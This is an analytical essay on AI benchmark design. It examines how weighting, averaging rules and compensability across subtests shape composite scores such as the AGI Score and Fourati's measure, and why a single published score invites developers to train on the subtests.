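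In July 2026 Epoch AI released *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), a benchmark that comes close to this proposal. It has 100 positions from a puzzle-like variant of a well-known game, and the model has to find the single best move in each. Epoch keeps the name of the game secret and doesn't publish the instructions, positions or models' answers, so that developers can't prepare for the benchmark.

That August, Epoch AI reported that AI systems had improved at these puzzles, even though developers are unlikely to have trained them on this game. If the common factor were purely contingent, the scores should have stayed flat, so the result is good evidence against that extreme explanation. It is weaker evidence about how much of the common factor is general, because systems could improve much less than the index would predict, and practice at other games may have helped.

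Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), an earlier benchmark from the same group, is similar but uses ordinary chess. Its positions are new, but anyone can generate more for training with the published software, so it is a less demanding test. The best model solved under 40% of the puzzles in December 2025, while the best two of five human players solved 75% of a somewhat harder sample.

*A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks* found that models' chess results most resembled their results on coding and paid work, as one would expect if all these tasks draw on the ability to plan several steps ahead. Many pairs of benchmarks had few models in common, and the author has little confidence that the grouping will last.

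In MirrorCode, models have to rebuild large software packages from scratch. Epoch AI reports that they do nearly as well in programming languages with little available training material as in common ones. They can't have learned a separate skill for each language from examples alone. But this is transfer within programming, and an AI developer that had invested only in coding could get the same result.

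The most demanding of these tests may be Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which uses an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch chose the game because models are unlikely to have memorised it. A model plays the opening section ten times and takes notes, and only the better of its last two attempts counts. When the benchmark launched on 1 July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported little sign that models learned from repeated play, and their scores were well below an expert's.

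That changed within three months. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI observed leading models playing better on average than the median person in its trials, and occasionally as well as the best. Astra's scores had jumped partly because it learned to exploit one card that bypasses much of the game's strategy, a trick the best human player had also found. Epoch banned the card to keep the test focused on broader learning, and Astra's published score comes from games without it.

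By October some models were also learning from practice. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the game's 21 objectives with ten attempts than with two. Training on familiar benchmarks alone does not easily explain this, because the model had to improve during the test. But the game had been a public benchmark since July, so developers could have prepared for it, or for learning from repeated play more generally.

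A computer can also check the results of games and programs, which makes it easy to train models on similar tasks. Epoch AI is less sure how well models generalise to work that is harder to check.

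## How much each subtest should count

Even if benchmark scores share a general factor, somebody has to decide how much each benchmark adds to the total. Using a plain average is also a decision, because it gives every subtest on the list the same weight and everything off the list a weight of zero. The weights affect which system scores highest and which subtests a developer gains most from training on.

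### The general formula

Hernández-Orallo writes the usual composite as a sum over tasks:

composite score = sum of (p(task) × expected result)

The expected result on a task is the average over many attempts, since luck can affect any one of them. The weights p(task) add up to 1 and work like probabilities, so the composite is the expected result on a task drawn at random with those probabilities. Choosing the weights therefore means judging which tasks matter, or how often they will come up, so a bank and a physics laboratory would need different weights.

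The formula also assumes that results on different tasks are comparable. If one task gives between 0 and 1 point and another between 0 and 10,000, the second almost entirely determines the total. Hernández-Orallo notes that this can be right, for example if both results are in euros. Usually it isn't, and the results have to be rescaled, which introduces further weights.

### Hidden weights

Suppose system A scores 90, 50 and 50 on three subtests, and system B scores 60, 65 and 65. Both average 63.3. Now let the first subtest have weight w, and let the other two share the rest equally:

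A's composite = 90w + 50(1 − w) = 50 + 40w

B's composite = 60w + 65(1 − w) = 65 − 5w

A's lead is 45w − 15, which is zero at equal weights (w = 1/3) and positive for any larger w. As the table shows, a publisher can change w without mentioning weights.

| What the publisher does | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the plain average | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| Gives the first subtest half the weight | 70 | 62.5 |
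| Adds a near-copy of the first subtest | 70 | 62.5 |
| Puts 200 questions in the first subtest and 100 in each of the others, then counts right answers | 70% | 62.5% |
| Marks the first subtest out of 1,000 and the others out of 100 | 333.3 | 243.3 |
| Adds a near-copy of the second subtest | 60 | 63.75 |

Near-copies are easy to add by accident. Two of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's analysis, OSWorld and OSUniverse, both test whether a model can operate a desktop computer, and a plain average would count that skill twice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) averages the variants of each video game first, so that games with more variants don't count for more. Somebody still has to judge whether a test is a variant or a new subtest.

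Splitting a subtest gives its topic more weight in an average, just as copying it does. *Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of twelve research problems, five of them in neuroscience. Three of those five were originally a single task about models of brain activity. The researchers sensibly split it because a good result on one part could hide a failure on another. But the split also raised the topic's share of the neuroscience average from one third to three fifths.

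### Mean and median scores on Atari games

Researchers in reinforcement learning ran into these problems with Atari video games, each of which has its own points system. Their usual remedy is the human-normalised score:

normalised score = (program's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

The normalised score sets random play at 0% and the human at 100%, so the gap between their raw scores implicitly determines how much each point counts. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced DeepMind's MuZero program, the human beat random play by about 520 points in Assault and 16,563 points in Beam Rider. An extra 1,000 points therefore adds 192 percentage points to the normalised score in Assault, but only 6 in Beam Rider.

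MuZero scored 27,665% in Assault, on a scale where random play is 0% and human level is 100%. That one result adds 485 percentage points to an average over 57 games, while bringing a program from random play to human level in another game adds less than 2.

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) compared several programs on the 57 games. The table shows three of them, including an improved version of an older program called R2D2.

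| | MuZero | Improved R2D2 | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5,662% | 5,462% | 4,766% |
| Median | 2,382% | 2,358% | 1,933% |
| Mean, with every game capped at 100% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| Games above the human score | 51 | 54 | 57 |

The programs rank in one order in the first two rows and in the reverse order in the last two. MuZero had the highest mean and median but scored no better than random play on Venture. Agent57 was the first program to beat the human score in every game.

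Researchers often preferred the median because a few huge scores can't inflate it. But Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) that a program could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that its program, MEME, beat the human score in all 57 games. Its median was 1,185%, well below the 2,041% the paper gives for MuZero.

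Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses it because Breakout, Boxing and Krull are so easy for programs that they would inflate a plain mean. The choice of average can decide which program wins. In *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025), on a scale where human play scores 1, a program called IMPALA-Macro beats plain IMPALA on the mean, by 18.0 to 16.6, but loses on the interquartile mean, by 2.7 to 3.2.

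Each of these averages rewards practice on different games. The mean favours games where the human score is low and points have no upper limit. The capped mean gives credit for improvement only on games where the program is still below human level. The median depends most on the games with scores near the middle, and *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) notes that tuning a program's settings for those games can produce a high median and a poor mean.

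### Coding agents whose worst tasks decide the score

A task's weight can also depend on how well the system did on it. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmarks that test how well AI agents can make existing software run faster. One of them, GSO, counts the tasks on which the agent's version is correct and at least as fast as an expert's.

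SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks. It divides the agent's speed-up by the expert's on each task and takes the harmonic mean of these ratios, an average that low values dominate. The score is 498 divided by the sum of (1 / ratio) over all tasks. A task where the agent matches the expert adds 1 to that sum, one where its speed-up is twice the expert's adds 0.5, and one with the lowest ratio the rules allow, 0.001, adds 1,000.

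An agent that matches the expert on 497 tasks and gets the worst possible result on one scores 498/1,497, or 0.33. Matching the expert on that task too would raise the score to 1, while doubling the speed-up on the other 497 would raise it only to 0.40.

The weight is nearly as concentrated in real results. Chen and colleagues found that the ten worst tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in the scores of eight publicly released submissions. For the agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, a single task accounted for 33.6%. When they capped the penalty so that no task could add more than 2 to the sum, six of the eight submissions changed rank.

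GSO and SWE-fficiency order 9 of the 28 possible pairs of submissions differently, and GPT-5 is seventh on one and second on the other. Scoring the SWE-fficiency results by GSO's rule reduced the number of pairs ordered differently to 6. So the scoring rule explains part of the difference, and the tasks probably explain much of the rest.

Chen and colleagues accept that a benchmark may reasonably penalize severe slowdowns. A company that can't tolerate a single bad failure might want this score. But ten of the 498 tasks mostly determine the score, so a reader who takes it as a summary of all of them would be misled.

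### Diverse benchmarks have unstable rankings

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how much rankings depend on such choices. They considered replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. On a yes-or-no task, every model should then get about half of the questions with replaced answers right. Replacing half the answers would lower a score of 90 to about 70 and a score of 60 to about 55.

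The two models stay in the same order on that task, but the gap between them halves, as it would if the task's weight were halved. If the first subtest in the earlier example were a yes-or-no test, this change would put B ahead by 61.7 to 56.7.

For each benchmark, Zhang and Hardt searched for the amounts of noise that would reorder the models most. They compared the result with the benchmark's diversity, which is 0 if all its tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings are as varied as random ones.

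| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that change order |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (8 language tasks) | 0.13 | 12% |
| GLUE (9 language tasks) | 0.16 | 11% |
| OpenLLM (6 tasks, from common sense to mathematics) | 0.82 | 54% |

Across seven benchmarks that average scores, diversity and instability had a correlation of .96. Part of this follows from logic, because no set of weights can change the order of two models if every task ranks them the same way. The correlation is probably also partly due to two artificial benchmarks that Zhang and Hardt added at the extremes, one with the same task copied 100 times and one with random scores.

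The percentages are also worst cases, because the search could cut one task's weight to a hundredth of another's, which few publishers would do. When the search had to leave at least half of each task's answers intact, the share for OpenLLM fell from 54% to 13%.

Some benchmarks avoid the problem of scale by using only the models' ranks on each task. A model's score is then its win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that it wins. But the ranking now depends on which other models take part. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, two models on nine tasks have 10 wins each. A fourth model joins, without changing how the existing three rank on any task, and the first model now has 16 wins and the second 19. (The paper prints 17 for the first, but its rankings give 16.)

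Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, implies that every ranking rule of this kind has some such flaw. If the tasks can rank models in any order at all, no rule can do all of the following:

- prevent one task from dictating the result
- respect unanimous verdicts
- keep the order of two models independent of which others take part

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) studies cases where the rankings are orderly enough that Arrow's theorem does not apply. The link between diversity and instability was weaker, at .61, for the win-rate benchmarks that Zhang and Hardt tested.

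### Weights matter more once developers train

If subtests correlate well, moderate changes in their weights make little difference to untrained test-takers. In the worked example at the start, all ten subtests correlate .49 with one another. Doubling the weight of five of them produces a composite that correlates .995 with the original, so the ranking of test-takers barely changes.

The new weights barely affect how well the composite measures untrained people, but they change how much training raises it. Under equal weights, a gain of one standard deviation in the specific skill for one subtest raises the composite by about 2.0 IQ points. Under the new weights, the same gain raises it by 2.7 points if the subtest is favoured, twice the 1.35 points for any other subtest.

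A developer also has to consider improvability, which is how much a subtest score rises for a given expenditure:

rise in composite for a given expenditure = weight × improvability

Each principled proposal for choosing weights therefore makes some subtests more attractive to train on than others.

### Equal weights

Publishers often choose equal weights because they have no good reason to favour any subtest, but deciding what to count equally is difficult. Artificial Analysis gives its four categories equal weight, so FrontierCode counts three times as much as GDP.pdf.

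If every possible problem counts equally, the no-free-lunch theorems show that no method does better than any other on average, because for every problem that suits a method there is an opposite one on which it does badly. Hernández-Orallo replies that in the real world a problem and its opposite are rarely equally likely. Some problems have to count more than others for one system to be better than another in general.

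With equal weights, a developer can raise the composite most by training on the subtests that are easiest to improve. Zhang and Hardt similarly object that an average rewards progress on an easy task more than progress on a hard one, even if both use the same scale. The possible gain also depends on the current score, since a model that already scores 90 on a subtest can't gain another 30 points.

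*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many subtests a developer would have to train on to reach the top of a leaderboard. It assumes that training on a subtest raises its score to 100% and changes nothing else. If the composite is a plain mean, the best plan is to train first on the subtests with the most room for improvement. The numbers below are for the median model.

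| Rule for combining scores | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 reasoning tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

If the composite is a median, training helps only on subtests where it can raise the model's score above the highest median among its rivals. If the composite is a win rate, training helps most on subtests where many rivals score higher than the model. Real training would probably have to cover more subtests than these figures suggest, because it rarely produces perfect scores and can make other results worse.

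### Weights by g-loading

If the aim is to measure general ability, the subtests that reflect it best should arguably count most. In a model where g is the only thing the subtests share, the best weights for estimating it in untrained people are proportional to:

g-loading / (1 − g-loading²)

With the loadings from the Scottish sample, Vocabulary (.83) would count about 4.3 times as much as Digit Symbol (.48). The same gain in standard deviations would also raise the composite more on Vocabulary than on any other subtest. This is a problem because anyone can study word lists, and a high loading doesn't protect a subtest from such training.

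For AI systems, researchers would have to calculate the loadings from the scores of models that developers have already been training for the benchmarks. The loadings would also depend on which benchmarks are on the list. Suppose three subtests correlate .5 with one another, and a fourth is added that is nearly a copy of the first, correlating .95 with it and .5 with the others. The first principal component gives each of the two near-copies 1.25 times the weight of either remaining subtest. Together, the near-copies count 2.5 times as much as either remaining subtest, compared with twice as much under equal weights. This method therefore makes the problem of near-copies worse and rewards training on the most common kind of task on the list.

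In practice, the difference from equal weights may be small, since the largest weights on Epoch AI's main component were fairly even.

### Weights by difficulty

Giving hard subtests more weight would address the complaint that averages reward easy progress. One simple method is to weight each subtest in proportion to the marks the average system loses on it. If the average system scores 75 on the first subtest in the earlier example and 50 on the other two, the weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and B beats A 64 to 58.

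Giving harder subtests more weight means that training on them raises the composite score most, at least if scores on them are about as easy to improve as scores on the easier ones. But a subtest can be hard for reasons that have little to do with general ability. Questions about obscure facts are hard for anyone who hasn't seen the facts, and a developer can add those facts to the training data. The weights also go out of date as systems improve, so the publisher has to recalculate old scores or stop comparing them with new ones.

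In the Epoch Capabilities Index, a benchmark affects the estimate of a model's capability most if it is neither too easy nor too hard for that model and its expected score rises steeply with capability. For a model at capability 145.4, one more point of capability should add 2 percentage points on WeirdML and about 5 on ARC-AGI. If Epoch finds the best fit by minimising squared errors, an extra percentage point on ARC-AGI moves the estimate about 2.6 times as far as one on WeirdML. A developer would gain most from training on steep benchmarks where the model scores near 50%.

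### Weights by complexity

Legg and Hutter avoid a hand-picked list of tasks altogether. Their measure, which they set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), covers every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game. Simple environments count more than complex ones:

intelligence = sum over environments of (2^(−K) × expected reward)

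K, the Kolmogorov complexity of an environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 20-bit program gets 1/1,024 the weight of one with a 10-bit program. An environment with simple rules can still be hard, as Go is. K can't be calculated in general, so the measure is more a definition of intelligence than a test anyone could give.

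The weights also depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. More formally, the choice is of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. One machine can run another's programs using a translator, so switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits. Mathematicians usually regard this change as harmless, but here K is in the exponent, so a change of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, changes a weight by a factor of more than 10^30.

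*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an environment in which one opening action brings a reward of 1 forever and the other brings 0 forever. A suitable choice of machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999, so every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first move.

They used the same construction against AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score if it and the test use the same machine. If AIXI's first move leads to no reward, AIXI scores almost nothing, while an agent that starts with a different move can score almost 1. With another choice of machine, an agent that does nothing gets very close to the top score.

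Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. A rule could require a short program that translates to and from some ordinary machine, but somebody would still have to choose the ordinary machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive a preferred set of machines from how short a program each one needs to simulate the others, and found that the calculation has no stable answer. Two researchers could therefore both apply the measure correctly and rank the same agents in opposite orders.

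Training raises the score most on the environments with the shortest programs on the chosen machine. Although the measure covers infinitely many environments, their weights add up to no more than 1, so some finite list always carries at least 99.9% of the total. If there were exactly one environment of each length, starting at 1 bit, the ten simplest would be enough.

Leike and Hutter's version of the measure discounts later rewards, so a lookup table of AIXI's moves for the first part of its lifetime would score almost as high as AIXI itself. But such a table would be astronomically large, and no program can calculate all of AIXI's moves, so the choice of machine is the more serious weakness.

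## Whether strength on one subtest may offset failure on another

A composite that adds up subtest scores lets a high score make up for a low one, whatever the weights. The degree to which it does so is called compensability. This matters little for most people, because those who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. But an AI system can be excellent at calculus and unable to remember yesterday's conversation, and you couldn't tell this from its total score.

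### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a composite in which strength in one domain can offset failure in another. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult, which corresponds to an AGI Score of 100%. The score covers ten domains adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy, each weighted at a tenth of the total to favour breadth.

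The table gives their results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, with each domain rescaled from 0 to 100.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 70 |
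| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier that day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | Copy out a text quickly | 30 | 30 |
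| **AGI Score** | | **27** | **57** |

These figures date from 2025, and in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only these two models. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the Hendrycks paper, forecast a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to the essay, Khoja said newer models had increased confidence in that forecast, but gave no new scores.

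### What the total can hide

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score could mislead. A system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on long-term memory storage, and this "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which fits poorly with a plain average. They therefore recommend publishing the ten domain scores alongside the total.

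As the total score rises, strong domains can offset less weakness in others. At 90%, a system can have full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth. At 95%, no domain can be below 50%, and at 100%, every domain must have full marks. Averaging therefore doesn't affect which systems count as AGI under this definition, but it greatly affects how close other systems appear to be.

High scores on some parts of a domain can also offset failure on others. GPT-5 scored 60 for auditory processing, with full marks for recognising speech, two-thirds of the marks for its voice, and zero for rhythm, musical judgement and distinguishing speech sounds. In seven of the ten domains, GPT-5 scored zero on at least one part.

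Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on material very similar or identical to the test. They advise evaluators to reword questions or use different ones of the same kind. Their framework also specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so a grader can always use newer tests. Newer tests, like other remedies for contamination, don't stop a developer from working through the published list of abilities one at a time.

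Khoja and Hiscott expect much of the progress to come from something like separate work on each domain. They review the gaps in each domain and conclude that ordinary engineering should close most of them, with only memory storage needing a breakthrough. They suggest that audio lagged because large companies gave it low priority, noting that a startup's voice models were well ahead. They also expect general progress to raise scores in several domains at once. But a developer who reached 100% by working on each domain separately would still meet the definition.

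### Capability contortions

A system can also use a strength to get around a missing ability, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". For example, if a language model can't store new information after training, users can supply the information again each time in its context window, the text it can work with at one time. The model then uses working memory in place of long-term memory. This workaround takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and doesn't scale to tasks that build up context over days or weeks.

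Hendrycks and colleagues' other example is a model that looks up facts with a search tool because its recall is unreliable. Search can correct many errors, but it doesn't give the model a memory of its own experience. They worry that such workarounds create a "brittle illusion of general capability".

It is hard to say which methods count as workarounds. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it arguably uses its strength in writing to make up for weakness in logic. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in a mode that can use such reasoning and counted the results. High cost can't be what makes a method a workaround, because training a language model is extremely expensive too. People also do long division on paper to get around the limits of working memory.

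This objection matters most if a system must score 100% to count as AGI. An AI might consist of several programs that are each weak alone but together can do whatever a well-educated adult can. It would fail a test that treated some of those programs as outside help, even though its users would find no ability missing.

What counts as part of an AI system can greatly change its score. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, with the standard software used for models from any company. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Someone who considers the adapter part of the product, rather than a substitute for memory, would choose the higher score.

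The idea of a contortion still helps predict where a system will fail. If a long context is only a substitute for memory, performance should fall once a task produces more material than the context can hold. Evaluators can test this by making tasks longer, without first deciding what real memory is. In Epoch AI's board-game benchmark, models took notes between attempts and some improved with practice, so notes can partly substitute for memory at that length.

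### When compensation is acceptable

Whether a high score on one subtest should offset a low score on another depends on how the total will be used. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, accepts such compensation in an index that only describes results, but rejects it when the intended use has a bottleneck or a red line that success elsewhere cannot make up for crossing.

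Reynolds gives a made-up example of a law firm that tests an AI research assistant on two kinds of employment request. After lawyers review the memos, serious defects remain in 1 of 200 on termination clauses and 18 of 200 on reasonable notice. The firm tolerates a rate of 3%. If nine in ten requests concerned termination clauses, the overall rate would be only 1.35%, but 9% of the reasonable-notice memos would still have serious defects. The firm also rules out a use if even one final memo contains a citation that can't be traced, however good the other memos are.

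Reynolds treats whether a high score on one subtest may offset a low score on another as a separate issue from whether points on different subtests are comparable and whether the total predicts performance on new tasks. Using a stricter average, which allows less offsetting, does not resolve either of the other two issues.

### From the arithmetic mean to the minimum

Generalised means make compensability adjustable. They use the same scores but add an exponent, p:

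generalised mean = (sum of score^p / number of subtests)^(1/p)

The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p = 1. It is undefined at p = 0, but its value approaches the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n scores) as p approaches 0. It gives the harmonic mean when p = −1 and approaches the lowest score as p falls towards minus infinity. The table compares two systems that each took two subtests.

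| Average | Scores of 50 and 50 | Scores of 90 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 50 | 50 |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 50 | 30 |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 50 | 18 |
| Minimum | 50 | 10 |

A lower exponent penalises unevenness more, and it also changes the weight of each subtest. For a small improvement, calculus gives:

weight = (1 / number of subtests) × (generalised mean / subtest score)^(1 − p)

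Under the arithmetic mean, the last factor is always 1 and both subtests have the same weight. For the uneven system, a point on the weak subtest counts nine times as much as a point on the strong subtest under the geometric mean, and 81 times as much under the harmonic mean. Under the minimum, only the weak subtest counts.

### Fourati's measure

Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain. Human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory, and a weak component can limit a whole engineered system. Fourati concludes that the arithmetic mean overstates progress.

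The argument that strength in one area can't offset failure in another is stronger for systems than for people. Correlations between human abilities don't show that a low score in one domain cancels a high score in another, and IQ itself is based on a sum. But a system that must remember what it learned on Monday to finish a job on Friday will fail without memory, however well it reasons.

Since there is no obviously right exponent, Fourati calculates the generalised mean for every exponent from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

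| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic) | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric) | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the whole range | 7 | 24 |

Fourati starts from a total of 58 for GPT-5, while Hendrycks and colleagues now give 57. The domain scores in the first table produce a final result of 23.

Averaging over exponents still requires someone to choose the range. GPT-5 would score about 45 with exponents from 0 to 1, and about 12 with exponents from −3 to 1. Fourati's range is a compromise between averages that hide a failure and averages that reduce almost every score to zero.

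As outside support, Fourati cites GPT-5's scores of about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of Chollet's puzzles. These are closer to 24 than to 58. GPT-4 got about 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark, close to its 7. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark's difficulty largely determines the percentage. For example, GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.1, scored 94% on a mathematics competition in Fourati's own data, but that doesn't make 94 the right measure of its generality.

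### What happens to a zero

A single zero makes the true geometric mean zero, so GPT-5's should be 0, not 16. Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with a tiny positive number, called a floor, which can represent the least ability that a test could detect. The size of the floor affects the result:

| Value used for GPT-5's memory storage | Geometric mean of the ten domains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
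| 0.000001 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 15 |
| 1 | 39 |
| 10 | 49 |

Fourati's main formula sets the floor at 0.000001 on a scale from 0 to 100, which would give a score of 10. The published score of 16 fits a floor of 0.0001, which matches the appendix's definition of the floor as one millionth of full marks. Fourati's average over exponents is about 23 with either floor.

*The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), a composite for comparing how efficiently organisations use AI, also uses a floor, set at one billionth. It has three measures, so an organisation with two perfect scores and a zero gets a geometric mean of 0.1 out of 100. With ten measures, nine perfect scores and a zero would give about 13. In a long battery, even a tiny floor lets the other subtests compensate for a complete failure.

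A zero may also result from the marking scheme. GPT-5 got no points for visual reasoning, although Khoja and Hiscott report that it scored 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning benchmark on which people average 88.9%. Giving a weak ability 0 instead of a low mark lowers an arithmetic mean only slightly, but it can reduce a geometric mean almost to zero.

The level at which scores are averaged also matters. Fourati finds that GPT-5's score of 70 for on-the-spot reasoning drops to 19, even with a floor, when a weighted geometric mean combines the parts of that domain. Without a floor, a zero in any part would reduce the whole domain's score to zero. Regrouping the same tasks can therefore change a geometric composite, while an arithmetic one stays the same as long as each task keeps its share of the total.

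### A token gain on the weakest subtest

Suppose GPT-5's developer raised its memory storage score from 0 to 10 and changed nothing else. The published AGI Scores come in whole points, each worth 10 on the scale used here, so this is the smallest improvement they would show. A feature that saved a few addresses between conversations might be enough, if the grader counted it as part of the system.

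The table shows the effect on each average. It also includes a system with full marks in nine domains and zero in memory storage. Fourati's measure uses the floor of one millionth of full marks.

| Average | GPT-5, memory 0 | GPT-5, memory 1 | GPT-5, memory 10 | Nine domains at 100, memory 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 57 | 57.1 | 58 | 90 |
| Fourati's measure | 23 | 36 | 48 | 38 |
| Geometric | 0 | 39 | 49 | 0 |
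| Harmonic | 0 | 9 | 37 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

Raising GPT-5's memory score from 0 to 10 would add only one point to the arithmetic mean, but it would lift the geometric mean from 0 to 49 and Fourati's measure by 25 points, to 48. Perfecting the other nine domains while memory stayed at 0 would take 330 points of improvement and lift Fourati's measure by 15 points, to 38.

Fourati simulates a larger improvement in memory, from 0 to 30, and presents the resulting rise in the overall score as a sign that fixing a bottleneck is worthwhile. But most of that rise comes from the first few points of improvement. Raising memory from 10 to 30 would add only about 6 points to the overall score.

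Token gains can matter even when no score is zero. Fourati also lists four models' scores on 17 ordinary benchmarks, from which we can calculate both averages.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2 | 39.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2 | 36.2 |

GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but a lower geometric mean, mainly because it scored 3.5 against Claude's 36.2 on a test of understanding computer screens. The geometric mean makes this real weakness visible. But on a very hard mathematics benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 1.0 and Claude scored 1.6, so both essentially failed. Closing that gap would raise GPT-5.1's geometric mean by 1.1 but its arithmetic mean by only 0.04. Even a perfect score on the mathematics competition where GPT-5.1 already had 94 would add less than 0.2 to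 its geometric mean.

A large reward for the first few points could be fair if they removed a real bottleneck. A system that remembers a little may be far more useful than one that remembers nothing, but a feature that saves only addresses won't help the system learn a new job. Both improvements can earn the same score. Stricter averages stop a developer from offsetting a failure with more points on a strength, but they make a token gain on the weakest subtest the best way to raise the total.

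## Why a single published score rewards training on subtests

Whatever averaging rule a publisher chooses, a developer who wants a higher total will look for the easiest way to raise it, which may be to train on the subtests. Economists have long studied the same problem in schools, hospitals and companies. Their models help estimate how much of a gain is likely to come from such training, and when adding subtests would reduce that share.

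### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein et al., 2026) cites examples from teaching, health care, policing and managers' pay. In each case, people judged by one number put more effort into whatever raised it and less into what it didn't measure.

The law applies to composites because their accuracy depends on how test-takers behave. In the first worked example, the composite correlated .95 with g, but only among people who had not trained on the subtests. Developers have good reason to train their models on subtests, since Gordienko and colleagues cite evidence that models that rank higher on a leaderboard also tend to gain more commercial users.

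Composites look especially easy to game because a developer can start with the subtest that is cheapest to train for, and readers who see only the total can't tell which one it chose. But a composite also gives the developer more to train for than a single benchmark does. We need a model of how a developer divides its spending among subtests to tell which effect is larger.

### A model of the developer's choice

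In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model in which an employee divides effort among several tasks. The employer can't see the effort and pays according to noisy measures of the results. The employee therefore favours the tasks that pay best for the effort, even if the employer cares just as much about the others. A teacher who is paid by test results, for example, has a reason to spend less time on anything the test doesn't cover.

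Haupt and colleagues adapt this model to benchmarks, with the publisher of a composite as the principal and an AI laboratory as the agent. Their model assigns weights to single questions, but the same mathematics works for subtests.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | The laboratory's effort on each activity, such as pretraining or fine-tuning |
| A | How much one unit of each activity raises each subtest score |
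| C | How steeply the cost of each activity climbs as the laboratory does more of it |
| Σ | How much each subtest score varies by chance, and whether the scores vary together |
| r | How strongly the laboratory dislikes risk |
| v | The published weight of each subtest |
| w | The value to society of one more point on each subtest |

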